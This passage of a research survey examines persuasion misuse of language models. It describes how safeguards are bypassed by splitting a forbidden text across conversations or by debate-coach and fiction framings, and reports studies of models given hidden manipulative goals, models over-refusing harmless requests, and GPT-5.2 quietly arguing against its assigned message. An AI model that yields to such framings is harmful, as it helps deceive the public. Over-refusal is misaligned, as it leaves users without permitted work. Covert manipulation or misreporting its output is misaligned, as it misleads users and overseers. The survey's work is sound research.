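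1. A forbidden text consists of smaller pieces and a structure that combines them. In symbols, *w = S({e₁, …, eₙ})*, where *w* is the forbidden text, each *e* is a piece and *S* is the structure.
2. Each piece is permitted on its own. If one isn't, the user can break it into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary, and a useful model must be allowed to print letters.
3. The filter judges each piece without seeing the others, because the user can ask for them in separate conversations.
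4. The user knows the structure and knows which pieces to request.

The user can therefore assemble the forbidden text from permitted replies. Making the filter more accurate would not help, since it was already perfect. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and borrow methods from that field, including access controls and user monitoring.

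They compare the problem to a loophole Isaac Asimov described in his fictional laws of robotics. Several robots that are forbidden to harm humans each carry out a step that looks innocent, and together they poison someone.

The second and fourth premises conflict in extreme cases. Individual letters are always permitted, but a user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the practical risk must be judged case by case. The argument matters when the pieces are large enough to save the user real work but small enough to look harmless, and the premises don't establish how often such pieces exist.

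The third premise is weaker if a company reviews all of a user's requests together. Glukhov and colleagues did not study such safeguards in detail, though they expected them to remain vulnerable to splitting. A company also sees only the text its own models produced. The user who produced articles about Africa also worked with images from Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connected an operation that Anthropic had disrupted to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

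### Where the argument is weak for persuasion

The first premise requires a forbidden text, and a covert campaign may not contain one. The café owner's agency could use exactly the same leaflet, speech, letter, posts, translation and summary as the residents. The agency, not the model, supplies the false names, hidden payments and accounts that make the campaign deceptive. So the argument doesn't strictly apply to such a campaign, but its practical conclusion still does, because a filter can't find deception in any one text if it isn't in all of them together.

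The second premise fails for many texts that are harmful in themselves. If a speech calls for a massacre, one of its pieces must contain the call, and a model that recognises it can refuse that piece. The user could write the call himself and ask only for the rest, but then the model would supply only an ordinary speech about a grievance. The refusal to insult Li Ying is a small real example, since the insults were one part of a larger operation and asking for them separately did not make them look more acceptable.

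The argument fits some manipulative texts better, such as a letter that misleads through its selection and order of true statements. A user could get each statement from a model, and every reply would be accurate, but he would have to do the arranging that makes the letter manipulative. He would also have to make separately written passages sound like one person, and a letter that depends on building up an emotion might lose its force.

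Users also gain different things from dangerous knowledge and persuasive writing. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge can learn something new from each reply, and the replies can add up to an answer the model would have refused to give. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore measures harm by how much forbidden information a user gains over many replies. The agency learns nothing new from a comment about a library, but the comment saves someone a few minutes of writing or lets him write in a language he speaks badly. A better measure for persuasion would be the labour and skill that the pieces replace, which is closer to the cost comparison by Williams and colleagues.

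Neither DisElect nor OpenAI's cases compares a refused campaign with its separate pieces. Researchers could give a model two briefs, one for the residents' campaign and one for the agency's, and record which it refuses. They could then request the pieces of each campaign in separate conversations and ask readers to sort them by campaign. If readers could not sort them, a model would have to refuse the residents' requests too in order to refuse the agency's.

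## Whether the recovered text still persuades

Even when a framing gets a model to write a text it had refused, the result may be worse than the model could have written. The writing may be weaker because the model holds back or because the lesson or story used as the framing distracts from the argument. The model may also add labels and disclaimers that warn readers, or tone down the claims so that the text makes a milder accusation than the user wanted.

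Some of these losses are easier to undo than others. A user can delete a label in seconds, but he has to write the missing part himself to restore a toned-down claim. He may not be able to repair weak writing at all, especially in a language he speaks badly.

### Weaker writing

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as maths, and found that getting past those refusals often made the answers much less accurate. This result may not carry over to persuasive writing, which has no single right answer.

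Costello and colleagues came closer to testing persuasion. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to chat with a model that argued for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating their belief again.

One experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Another experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards. It raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9 in the same two conditions.

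The safeguards therefore did little to protect people from GPT-4o on this subject. The small gap between 13.6 and 11.9 could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a true gap of nearly 4 points, more than a quarter of the effect. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison between versions is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment.

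The result is weak evidence about recovered text, because both versions of GPT-4o tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, leaving little refused text to recover. It is evidence against the idea that safety training makes a model argue feebly for things it should not support, since the standard GPT-4o would then have done clearly worse. But OpenAI may never have trained GPT-4o to avoid conspiracy theories, in which case safety training would not have weakened its arguments here.

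Other evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected most of the false answers that Dementaviciute and colleagues told it to support, but was very convincing when it did support one. The models that Yi and colleagues tested often portrayed subtle schemers as crude bullies, which suggests that asking for a story can produce weaker manipulation.

### Detachable text

A text is detachable if someone can lift it out of the surrounding text and use it with little editing. A debate speech in a lesson plan is usually detachable, because the teacher's notes come before and after it and the speech works without them. A letter printed in full in a thriller is also detachable, as is most labelled compliance in DeflectBench, where the label is separate from the fallacy.

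The position of the commentary matters more than its length. Kanke reports that Claude Opus 4.7's replies averaged 493 tokens (word fragments), compared with 65 for Grok 4.3. Much of the difference may be commentary. If it comes before and after the attack, a user can delete all of it and keep the attack.

Detaching a text is harder when the disclaimers are part of the argument. Suppose a model writes a speech against a new tram line in which the speaker concedes at each step that the figures support the tram, then explains why people might worry anyway. If a user cuts the concessions, the rest of the speech responds to points that are no longer there. The same problem arises in a scene where the speaker keeps replying to a heckler.

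The user can rewrite such a text, but the more he rewrites, the less work the model saves him. Researchers could measure detachability as the time needed to make a recovered text usable, divided by the time needed to write one from scratch. The studies of framings discussed so far didn't measure this, so a speech that needs one deletion counts the same in their compliance rates as one that needs an afternoon's work.

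In a live chat, the reader sees each reply as soon as the model produces it, so whoever runs the chat can't edit replies by hand and needs software to catch labels before the reader sees them. Most experiments on people use live chats, but most of the texts that users recover through framings are fixed texts that they have time to edit.

### What a label does if it stays

The effect of a label depends on what it tells readers, and saying only that a machine wrote the text makes very little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, which moved their views by 9.74 points on average. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded people,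 although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

Disclosing a model's intention to persuade weakens its effect much more than labelling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a model that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, 13.1 among those who saw an "AI-generated" label, and 6.3 among those who also saw the model's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

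In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) reduced persuasion by a similar amount with less information. Before a political chat, some participants read a short warning that developers or users can prompt a model to persuade, and that the model may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in views by 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

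A label on a smear usually names the tactic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this kind of labelling in live conversations, where 488 participants sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, an interface named the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, highlighted the wording and explained what the model might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's goal than those of the other participants. Because the interface also gave explanations and exposed the hidden goal, the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from naming the tactics.

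In earlier interviews with 12 people, the same researchers found that the interface added little when the manipulation was already obvious. A label may therefore help readers less with a crude insult than with a misleading comparison they would otherwise accept.

If these results carry over to written texts, a label that stays attached could cut a text's persuasive effect by half or more. It would partly protect students who read a labelled smear in class, but not people who read the smear after a campaigner has deleted the label.

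A warning can also help readers after they have been exposed to persuasive text. Costello and colleagues told participants who had chatted with a model arguing for a conspiracy theory that it had probably misled them, then had another model rebut its false claims. Participants' average belief in the theory fell below its level before the chats. This worked because the researchers knew whom the model had misled and could correct its claims immediately, which is rarely possible with an anonymous leaflet.

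### Leaving out the manipulation

A model might write the requested argument but leave out the guilt-tripping or fearmongering. Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence on how much less persuasive this would make the argument. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as turning a participant against a policy, and varied its other instructions. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another they mentioned no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The control group had only one-sided cards to read.

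The experiments covered public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, and a choice between two invented health supplements. Participants could also act on their views, for instance by signing a petition, staking a small bonus on their investment plan, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement. They learned only afterwards that the petitions and supplements were not real.

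The rows on switching sides cover only people who started out against the option that the model or the cards favoured.

| Share of participants | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
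| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy experiments, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. But the extra manipulation made little difference to how many people switched sides on policy or investments, and the small gaps could be due to chance. A text without these tactics may therefore persuade almost as well as one with them.

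Health was the exception, where the model persuaded more people than the cards did only when it was instructed to manipulate. Participants found the model repetitive and less helpful on this subject, and the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. In one part of the investment experiment, the instruction to manipulate also made people more likely to commit further to an option they already preferred.

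Some tactics may backfire. In the policy chats, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because someone was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues did not test models as tools for writing campaign material. A leaflet may depend more on emotional wording than a chat does, because a model in a chat can answer each objection as it comes up.

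### Leaving out the falsehoods

Leaving out false claims can reduce persuasiveness more, depending on the subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest set of experiments, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Training models to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring arguments to the person never added more than a point. Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

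Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive. But that test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

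Costello and colleagues tested the opposite instruction in an experiment with 818 people, telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for conspiracy theories, its share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against the theories hardly changed.

Two things reduced the effect. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o kept only 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction. Weaker arguments therefore account for somewhat more than half of the loss, and changes of side account for the rest.

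These findings are compatible, because most political causes have plenty of facts in their favour. A model can replace a false claim about housing policy with a true one, but it will struggle to do this when arguing that the moon landing was faked. A ban on false claims would therefore weaken a conspiracy pamphlet much more than an ordinary campaign leaflet.

Arguments for a conspiracy theory can persuade even when they rely on true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A recovered text of this kind doesn't need false claims to persuade, so a fact-checker may find nothing to correct.

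### Softening the claim itself

Some models keep the subject of a request but weaken the accusation. On InfoOps Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol often did this and never made a claim more harmful. Mistral's three small models made the claim more harmful in more than 60% of their replies, for instance by inventing a new accusation.

Deleting a disclaimer won't bring back a missing accusation, but a propagandist may find it easy to add back himself, since the user in Quelle and colleagues' test supplies the claim in the prompt. The model has then saved him only the work of writing the sentences around it. He loses more if he wanted the model to invent supporting evidence and it refused. Quelle and colleagues used a model to classify the claims as softened, preserved or made worse. Its labels matched human labels 84.6% of the time, so some of the milder changes are uncertain.

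GPT-5.2 often argued against the message it was told to promote. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models. When told to support a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points. It openly refused in only 15.6% of conversations but argued against the theory in 62.5%. Someone who wanted a leaflet would read such a reply and discard it, but someone running unattended chats would be turning people against his own cause.

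People who change their minds may also not say so publicly, which matters because influence operations seem to depend more on reach than on wording. In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat. Three of the four models raised belief when they argued for a theory, but with each of them the share of participants willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically clear. When the models argued against a theory, that share fell by about 24 points across all four.

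### The missing test on readers

None of these experiments compared labelled, unlabelled and freely written versions of the same text. Kanke lists the effect of labelled compliance on readers as a question for future work. The phishing trial with older volunteers didn't answer that question either.

A direct test would need four groups of readers. One would read an article that a model wrote freely, one a recovered version with its label, one the same recovered version without the label, and one nothing on the subject. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled copies would measure the effect of the label. The difference between the unlabelled copy and the freely written article would measure how much persuasiveness the text lost because the framing weakened the writing and softened the claims.

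Researchers can't easily get a freely written version from a model that refuses the plain request. They could instead train one copy of a model to refuse a harmless subject, as in the maths experiments, and have an untouched copy write the same article freely. This would also avoid exposing readers to anything dangerous. But a refusal added for an experiment might affect a model's writing differently from one a developer trained into it.

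The test would also have to be large. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chats with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, which implies the messages moved people by about 7 points. If a framing reduced that effect by a fifth, the difference would be only about 1.4 points. Costello and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with and without its safeguards, with roughly 950 people who heard arguments for a theory, had a margin of error of more than 2 points either way. Detecting the smaller difference would probably take several thousand readers.

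## What safety training teaches a model to refuse

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote attacks under the debate-coach framing that it had refused to write on a plain request, so those refusals must have depended partly on something other than the attacks. The likely source is safety training, much of which consists of examples. A model can learn anything that fits the examples, including details that tend to accompany harm but aren't harmful themselves.

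### How a harmless detail becomes a reason to refuse

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. In training, developers pair this request with a refusal and adjust the model to make the refusal more likely. The request is bad because it involves deception, but it also contains an appeal for help and mentions a video and a product endorsement. The training example doesn't show which of these features led to the refusal.

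A model that refuses all product videos fits the training data just as well as one that refuses only deceptive ones, unless the data also include examples of the model helping with honest product videos. With those examples, refusing every product video fits the data badly, and training corrects it.

Developers do mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

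*total error = α × error on refusing harmful requests + (1 − α) × error on answering harmless requests*

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the model learns only from refusals. Lowering α gives the harmless examples more weight, but they mainly keep the model from refusing similar requests. For example, training on a thousand answered cooking questions does little to prevent refusals of requests about product videos.

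### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues that a model learns to associate with refusal. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to remove only the harm. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it.

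They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to stop refusing. With α at 0.2, its refusal rate on the triggers rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. GPT-4o reworded the triggers to be less and less like the originals, and the model refused 45.4% of the least similar versions.

That 26-point drop is good evidence that closeness to the harmful examples matters. But the most distant versions were harmless and had little in common with any harmful request, so much of the over-refusal apparently did not depend on that closeness. With α at 1, the model refused every trigger and 96.4% of the most distant versions, which suggests it had learned to refuse almost anything.

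The researchers also looked at internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes from a prompt before it replies. They gave Llama 2 similar training and compared its states for everyday questions with its states for the triggers. The states for the everyday questions it refused were closer to the trigger states than the states for those it answered.

This fits their account but doesn't show that shared details caused the refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, and that by the very end of a prompt, internal states group requests by whether the model is about to refuse them. The retrained Llama 2 refused about 95% of the triggers, so the internal states for any question it was about to refuse may have resembled those for the triggers simply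 because it was about to refuse both.

### Training on the triggers

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose pairing the triggers with helpful answers and using these pairs as the harmless part of the training data. They needed 248 examples. For comparison, they also trained the model with about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| Llama 3 | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
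|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers reduced over-refusal far more than Alpaca did, but they also led the model to answer harmful requests somewhat more often. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their level before training, but in their own figures for this model, refusals remain above that level. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the 8.0% may have been useless to the person asking.

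The model trained with Alpaca refused a sum about apples, which has almost nothing in common with a burglary, so shared details can hardly explain the refusal. Perhaps the Alpaca examples differed from the harmful ones in many ways besides harm, such as style and subject, and the model used whichever differences were easiest to learn. It could then mistake a maths problem for a harmful request. The triggers match the harmful requests in nearly everything except harm, so a model trained with them has few other differences to learn.

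A close match seems to matter. When the researchers trained the model on the most distant rewordings instead, it refused 60.3% of everyday questions, about as many as with Alpaca.

### The wording of the refusals

The form of the refusals in the training data can also push a model towards relying on surface cues. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) distinguish two signals in a prompt, its meaning and its surface pattern of words. A question about blowing up a balloon shares much of its wording with one about blowing up a house, but means something entirely different.

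Refusals in training data usually consist of a stock statement, such as an apology, followed by reasons. Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests the same and varied the refusals. They took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with no previous instruction or safety training and trained them on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones. They then asked each model harmless questions that sounded harmful.

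| Refusals in the training data | Harmless questions answered (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|
| Stock statement and reasons | 39% |
| Stock statement only | 48% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% |

All four versions still complied with only 2–6% of openly harmful requests. Reasons that name the act probably help because the model must work out what the user wants in order to predict them, whereas it can predict a stock apology from almost any feature of the request.

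Much of the problem seems to come from using a fixed opening, whatever its content. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Replacing the stock statement with 15 differently worded ones raised the share answered from 39% to 55%.

In another experiment, they trained five models, each with a different chosen word, such as "shoot". The training responses used the stock statement only when the harmful request contained that word, and gave reasons alone for the rest. Each model was about 6 to 17 percentage points less likely to answer harmless questions containing its own word than the models trained with other words. There were only 50 questions per word, so the smallest difference amounts to three answers, but all five differences go in the same direction.

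Guard models, which screen text for harm, can learn a similar pattern. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that they use the wording of refusals as a shortcut, which is consistent with an imbalance in their training data.

### Harm without alarming words

Papers by Xue and colleagues and by Kim and Kim explain why models refuse harmless requests, but refusals of harmful requests may not depend on the same cues. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* by sorting existing prompts into four groups of 120, based on whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words.

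Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all of the harmful prompts, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming and 8% of those that didn't. If the model had learned only to spot alarming words, it would have answered many of the harmful prompts that lacked them.

Rates of 100% can hide a small effect, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Harm mattered much more than vocabulary in both models.

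Kwon calls the gap between 59% and 8% an upper bound on the effect of vocabulary on harmless prompts, because the two harmless groups came from different collections and may have differed in style as well. The harmful prompts all came from one collection, which makes that comparison fairer. But both models are very small by current standards, and a prompt can be blatantly harmful without containing any word from a list.

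These results are compatible with refusal triggers, since an alarming word can be enough to cause a refusal without being necessary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Adding an irrelevant alarming word to prompts that the models had answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. Changing a single word while keeping the request's meaning also affected refusals, in both harmless and harmful prompts. In the harmful prompts, the word that named the harm generally mattered most.

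Zhang and colleagues also added words that they expected to reassure one of the models, including words related to fiction, education and professional work. None of these groups detectably lowered refusals. The debate-coach framing therefore probably works by changing what the user appears to be asking for, not just by including the reassuring word "students". The study didn't compare models before and after safety training, so it can't show where the sensitivity to words comes from.

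### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. When Zhao and colleagues shifted models' internal states along a direction associated with harmfulness, the models judged harmless requests to be harmful. Shifting them along a direction associated with refusal tended to make the models refuse without changing their judgment of whether a request was harmful. This fits the study of scientific misconduct, in which models usually recognised disguised misconduct but mostly helped anyway.

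*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigated which information affects whether a model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request to a closely matched one, then measured how far the model's refusal and moral judgment shifted. In OLMo-3 7B, copying only the part that carried moral content produced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but 24% of the full effect on refusal. A single signal for harm had about the same effect on refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures for moral content were 79% for moral judgment and 85% for refusal.

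Llama's refusals seem to draw on broad moral content, while OLMo's depend on a much narrower sense of harm. Consistent with this, OLMo refused only about 17% of requests with the most harmful intentions, while Llama refused nine out of ten. However, the OLMo experiment used just 42 pairs of requests, and one of its statistical checks could not rule out chance as the cause of the gap between judgment and refusal.

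If this difference is real, it matters a lot for persuasive writing. A narrow signal for harm may barely respond to an unfair attack on a fictional debater, because the attack involves no weapon and no injured person. A signal for broader moral content, which could include unfairness, might respond to it. Manipulation is also often implicit, and *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that models refuse less reliably when they have to infer a harmful aim than when the prompt states it.

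### The first words of a reply

An older explanation for brittle refusals is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Llama 2's chat version began about 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the version without safety training begin with a refusal phrase, its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

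Qi and colleagues suggest that training encourages this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't normally begin by helping and then stop, so the examples don't show how to recover from a bad start. When training scores the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a bad start to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. The usual form of training on examples pushes up the model's score for the correct next word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. At a probability of 10%, the push is 0.9, and at 99% it is 0.01. After an apology, the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable, so most of the learning happens in the apology. The effect is weaker in practice than in this example, because the probabilities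 Lyu and colleagues measured later in the replies were closer to 50%.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models newer than Llama 2, such as gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, and concluded that training models to refuse later in a reply only moved the weak point. Some recent methods train a model to assess a request before answering it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that the effects of such training spread across the whole assessment, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found lasting changes in both the reasoning and the final answer. But *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models that show internal signs of refusal early in their reasoning, then lose them before they reply.

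Shallow training would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most unethical persuasion tasks but used manipulative tactics heavily in the ones it accepted. It fits some newer models less well. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepts a request for misleading text and then corrects the falsehood, so whatever restrains it also affects the body of the reply. Shallow training also doesn't explain why a debate coach and a campaigner get different opening words, which requires something in the request to change the model's decision before the reply begins.

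### The pull towards helping

Safety training also competes with training that rewards a model for doing what users ask, including creative work such as writing a villain's speech or arguing an assigned side. A request for a demagogue's speech in a play resembles both the creative tasks the model has learned to complete and the hateful speeches it has learned to refuse. Because the framing adds a reason to help without removing the reason to refuse, the model may write the speech even if it recognises the content as hateful.

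Developers can shift this balance but can't easily escape it. The remedy for refusal triggers, for example, made Llama 3 answer more requests of both kinds. Later training can also undo earlier refusals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that rewarding compliant answers weakened refusals even in models trained to have a good character. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) hypothesizes that some harmful compliance comes from accommodating users too much, and not only from a lack of refusal examples. It found that making a model less sycophantic didn't by itself show that the model had become safer.

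Some framings make models refuse more, so a general tendency to help can't fully explain the effect of framing. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused far more often when the user claimed to be running a political campaign. A campaign worker has an ordinary writing task and a reason for it, just as a coach does, so the models must have learned to treat the two purposes differently.

The remedy that worked for burglary may also be harder to apply to persuasion. GPT-4o could remove the theft from a request about a filing cabinet and still have a sensible request to answer. Removing the unfairness from a request for a smear might leave little to answer, and a leaflet for a covert campaign may contain nothing objectionable to remove.

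### Which account fits persuasive writing

None of these training studies focused on persuasive writing. They mostly used plainly harmful requests, so their results probably apply best to persuasive writing that is also plainly harmful. A speech calling for a massacre is harmful however it is worded, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused nearly all requests for such writing. These refusals fit Kwon's finding that harm matters more than vocabulary.

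For milder manipulation, accompanying cues seem to matter more. In DeflectBench, Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter with self-described campaigners than with people who openly wanted to manipulate an opponent. A model that responded mainly to harmful intent should have done the reverse. In the older test of election disinformation, refusals varied with the supposed writer's politics, which have nothing to do with whether a text is deceptive.

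However, GPT-5.5 may be cautious about mentions of a campaign partly by design, because OpenAI restricts some kinds of political persuasion. If so, the caution extends too far, since the same rules allow ordinary campaign speeches.

The most plausible account is therefore that safety training teaches models to recognise some kinds of harm fairly well, but that when the harm is faint, refusal depends more on details such as a named target or a stated job. A framing can change those details while leaving the text much the same. Models' tendency to help matters most in these close cases.

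On this account, brittle refusals should be most common for mild manipulation and rarest for open incitement. The medical disinformation test fits this prediction poorly. Gemini 3.0 Pro apparently identified the false health claims as harmful easily when asked for them directly, but it always produced them when given a character to play.

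## Why a persuasive text does not show whether it will be misused

Better training could stop models from reacting to harmless details that they have learned to associate with refusal, but they still could not determine what users will do with a text. Even a complete analysis of a request for a fundraising letter, including how each sentence will affect a reader, would not show whether the money will go to a hospital or into the user's pocket.

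Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make this point about misuse in general. They argue that a model can't reliably prevent misuse, because the harm usually depends on where and how someone uses the output, which the model doesn't see. Applied to persuasive writing, the argument has five steps:

1. The same text can serve honest and dishonest ends.
2. A decision about whether to write it must therefore rest on context, meaning who wants the text and why.
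3. The user supplies that context, and the model can't check it.
4. Honest users supply the same context.
5. A policy that serves honest users therefore also serves anyone who imitates them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly for the first two steps. The argument doesn't depend on any weakness in the model, so if it is sound, reframed prompts will overcome some refusals no matter how well developers train their models. But every step has exceptions, which narrow the conclusion considerably.

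### One text, two purposes

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which they say is just a regular email. It might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model isn't shown. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write ordinary work emails too. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, had already made a similar point about spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. They thought such messages would be hard to tell from marketing emails.

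Checking a text's facts doesn't show whether it will be misused either. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a real news story and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. That difference may partly reflect how many people saw each kind, so it doesn't mean that misleading material is 50 times as persuasive to an individual reader.

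Some content, however, is harmful in almost any use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and give sexual images of children as an example. Among persuasive texts, a call for a massacre comes close. Many scam letters are also recognizable as fraud from their wording, for instance because they demand a fee before the reader can collect a prize.

Nearly every text has some honest use. Even scam letters do, since companies send simulated ones to their own employees. But for some texts, the honest uses are so rare, or the harm so great, that a developer doesn't need to know the purpose.

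Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception in their essay. They corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't see whether the subject consented, which makes these images a good example of the general rule. They still think it is reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because honest users lose fairly little. Blocking all emails would be much harder to justify.

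### Deciding without context

The example of nude images shows that the second step is too strong, because a developer can refuse everyone or serve everyone without knowing the context. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat hard limits on what a model may do as a separate goal from alignment, which often depends on context and people's preferences. These limits should hold even when users try to get around them. OpenAI's 2025 ban on recruiting pamphlets for violent extremists was such a limit, since users could not lift it by stating a purpose.

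In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A law teacher commenting on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, pointed out that people can also misuse planes and medicines, yet governments regulate how companies design them. Another reader thought Narayanan and Kapoor's essay confused the claim that a model's properties aren't enough to ensure safety with the claim that they don't matter.

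These replies rebut the essay's title more than its content, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse isn't useless. A narrower form of their argument still holds, which is that a developer needs context to treat honest and dishonest users differently. The developer may not want to distinguish between them when the request is for a speech calling for a massacre, but has to when it is for a fundraising letter if the goal is to help charities without helping frauds.

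### What a model can check

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for the third step. Its example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to make a virus that evades the immune system. Safety training can teach a model to consider the user's apparent purpose, but the model infers that purpose from what the user says, which is easy to make up.

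However, a model can get some context from other sources. A company that runs a debate-training website can describe the site in the system prompt. A model with a search tool can look up whether a charity exists. A reader of AI Snake Oil noted that training a model for a specific use also builds in some context.

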